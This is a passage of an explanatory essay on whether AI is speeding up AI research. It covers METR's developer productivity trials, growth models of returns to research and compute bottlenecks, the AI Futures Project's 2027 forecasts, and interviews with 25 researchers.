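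METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced the new developers' time per task by an estimated 4%, with a confidence interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) warns that these data are unreliable because some developers and tasks had dropped out of the experiment. Developers who expect AI to save them a whole day are the least willing to risk working without it. If they stay away, or withhold the tasks best suited to AI, the trial is left with the developers and tasks that AI helps least. METR (2026) therefore thinks that AI probably sped up developers by late 2025, and that the true effect could be much larger than 4%.

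Neither trial took place inside an AI company, and both measured how long a task took, not the progress of research. A company could test the recursive claim more directly by randomly assigning whole projects to use either the newest model or last year's. The teams would have equal staff and chips, and the company would compare how far each team lowered the loss of a small model. This would be a swap test with people in the loop. But the teams with the older model might fall behind for months, and the researchers who refuse to write code without AI would probably object to being on them.

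## Models and forecasts of compounding improvement

Even if AI is already speeding up AI research, the speed-up may not compound. Better AI models help researchers find the next improvement, but researchers tend to find the easiest ones first, so later improvements take more work. Economists compare these two effects using an economic model they originally built for whole economies.

### When gains speed up and when they fade

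Let A be software efficiency, or how much AI a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Let S be research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. In the model,

dA/dt = S × A^(1−β).

The growth rate of efficiency, A, is therefore S / A^β, where S is effort and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady. Returns to research, r, equal 1/β.

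Companies can hire human researchers only gradually. But if AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling |
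|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 26 months | 117 months |

AI improves AI in every row, but progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

This acceleration cannot continue forever. With r at 1.2, the model implies that efficiency would double infinitely many times within 55 months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

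The model also breaks down when the number of researchers grows very fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 for a day's research. If agents reached expert level at today's running costs, that would be enough for some 20 million researchers. But Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Even 20 million researchers could not finish a series of experiments in an afternoon if each experiment depended on the result of the last.

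### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the number of times software efficiency doubled by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. If efficiency doubled ten times while effort doubled eight times, r would be 1.25.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made the most detailed estimates of returns (r) in 2024. Computer chess had the best data, because Elo ratings record how much programs improved over time. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they estimated r at 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 1 is little more than one standard error away, so the data can't rule out acceleration. Still, chess has rules and an objective as clear as any task's, so clear rules evidently do not guarantee returns above 1. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI's economic effects,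 reports that Erdil and colleagues found returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software.

Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1, but the other two intervals extended down to 0.73 and 0.38.

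Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. Many language models use residual connections, for example, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. They put annual growth rates at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, and guessed that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs by their shares gives

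r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The two methods thus give central estimates on opposite sides of the threshold for language models.

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, calculated how fast progress could accelerate if the estimates from paper counts are right. On average across the three fields, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. This assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else limits progress.

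The 17-month figure also depends on a second parameter, λ, the power to which Chan and colleagues raise research effort, so that r is λ/β. They set λ at 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, and researchers who duplicate one another's work would push it below 1. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, a tenfold acceleration would take about 44 months. An estimate of r can therefore suggest that progress will accelerate, but it doesn't establish that this will happen quickly.

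Other errors could bias estimates of r in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, and some inventions, including the transformer, help much more at large scale. The estimates may therefore count gains from more chips as gains from research, which would make them too high. But most also omit improvements to scaffolds and post-training, which would make them too low.

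At the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in early 2025 that automating AI research could set off a software-driven intelligence explosion. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated its size, assuming that r falls as software approaches its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures combine many guesses, but they show that r can start above 1 without leading to an enormous leap.

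### Can AI labour replace computing power?

The main objection to these models is that research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. More efficient software can multiply the number of automated researchers, but it does not produce more chips.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to computing by σ%. When σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so extra labour adds nothing. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour raises output only up to a ceiling, and when σ is 1 or more, it can keep raising output indefinitely.

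Suppose labour L and computing K start out equally important, so that research input is

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If K stays fixed and L grows without limit, research input can rise by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 32 when ρ is −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83). Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives a maximum speed-up of about 30 for this value, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI. The ceiling is 2 if σ is 0.5 and about 1,000 if σ is 0.91, so a small error in σ can greatly change the predicted speed-up.

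The available estimates are much less precise than that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on AI companies' computing power and wages, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, computing power and labour were strong substitutes, so computing power need not hold back an acceleration. In the second, σ was close to 0, so extra labour would achieve little without more chips.

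The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs. If a company has enough computing power for ten such experiments, and both its computing power and the size of its largest models grow tenfold, it can still run only ten. Better algorithms alone don't remove this limit, because they improve the efficiency of experiments and frontier training equally.

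Ho and Whitfill also consider the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. Extra AI labour then always helps, but r must be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which they put at about a third. Even their highest central estimate of r falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. On this assumption, progress would fade after full automation.

Chan and colleagues list several ways around the shortage of computing power. AI researchers might get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, run experiments more efficiently, switch to approaches that need less computing, or find some improvements by reasoning alone. Researchers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models, so the strict version of the objection is probably too strong. But the agents in METR's NanoGPT trial had plenty of chips for small experiments and still gained only about 1.5%, which suggests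 that small experiments are not enough without better ideas. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the objection directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software.

AI could also help to produce more chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider feedback loops in hardware and the wider economy as well as in software. These loops could ease the hardware constraint, but building factories takes years. Software progress also takes time, because a frontier training run can last three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model between runs, though nobody knows by how much.

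### Research that AI cannot do

All the calculations above assume that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that people must do a tenth of the work, and that this tenth must grow in proportion to the rest. Even if every researcher moves to that tenth, research becomes at most ten times as fast, however good AI is at the other nine-tenths.

In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a 1% improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. If μ is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement cuts that share from a tenth to a hundredth, which raises the ceiling in the example from ten to a hundred. If μ is 0, the ceiling stays at ten. Acceleration can therefore continue even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as AI takes them over quickly enough.

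This model doesn't include verifiers, but they could have a large effect on μ. Some research skills, such as choosing a good question, have no agreed score to train on. μ could be high if these skills emerge as models become more capable in general, but if each skill needs its own verifier, people may have to keep doing this work long after AI has taken over the rest. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

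### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known scenario of automated AI research, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had reached about two-thirds of the scenario's pace and pushed its expected date for artificial general intelligence back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system that codes so well that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

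The group has also changed how it predicts the arrival of the automated coder. It used to rely on METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any would be long enough. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals, so engineers who work twice as fast with AI would later work three times as fast, then five times. This method avoids the problem with time horizons, but it requires measuring productivity, which is difficult.

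The group made its largest change in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

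Their most important evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But if AI's share of the acceleration stayed the same, METR's plausible range would put the speed-up between 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold. The lower figure would give much less reason to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027.

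Other forecasters reacted to the same evidence. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argued that many people were reacting late to what the companies had been saying for months.

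This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasts are not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community whose members were responding largely to one heavily redacted METR report. Most of them still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

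### Interviews with 25 researchers

People who build AI systems disagreed about automated research well before these revisions. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

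Most of the researchers interviewed expected AI to progress from helping programmers to doing research by itself, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven researchers named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data.

Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought validation was the real difficulty, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling which are good. One PhD student added that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. If so, AI research lacks a verifier for its most important ideas,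 although it has one for small improvements.

The split between companies and universities has several possible explanations. Company researchers see unreleased models and have seen earlier objections proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards criticism, and that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a researcher's reputation.

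The interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common each view is. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed, and Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. The interviews also predate the mathematical results and company measurements of 2026. Field later reported in the newsletter The Attack Surface that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research".

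### What divides forecasters and sceptics

A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that progress on measurable tasks will carry over to the rest of research. Mowshowitz notes that much of the discussion treats "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, as the main remaining limit. The AI Futures Project expects AI to overcome that limit soon, but there are reasons to expect it to take longer. Two models failed to match a recent human training method, and reviewers rejected both agent-written papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, though newer models may do better.

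Naam questions whether the measurements describe real work. Forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks imply that AI will soon complete projects that take people years. Naam argues that forecasters should give more weight to records of how companies use AI. Those records cover only a few months, but they are closer to what is being forecast.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees mainly about the effects of faster research. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and many applications need cautious testing in the real world. This could be true even if r is well above 1, since AI might improve very quickly inside a company while hospitals and courts take years to adopt it. The argument is weaker against forecasts of automated AI research, because AI companies adopt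 their own models almost immediately.

Economists who study the feedback loop directly have reached a less definite conclusion than either side. METR (2026) summarises a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. METR lists many reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but finds overwhelming evidence for none of them. It can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and describes its numerical estimates as very loose. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

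CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. If Anthropic's progress sped up again next year, some people would attribute it to AI compounding its own gains, while others would credit new chips or a human discovery. More detailed figures could narrow the disagreement. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. This would help economists estimate both r and how far AI labour can replace computing power.
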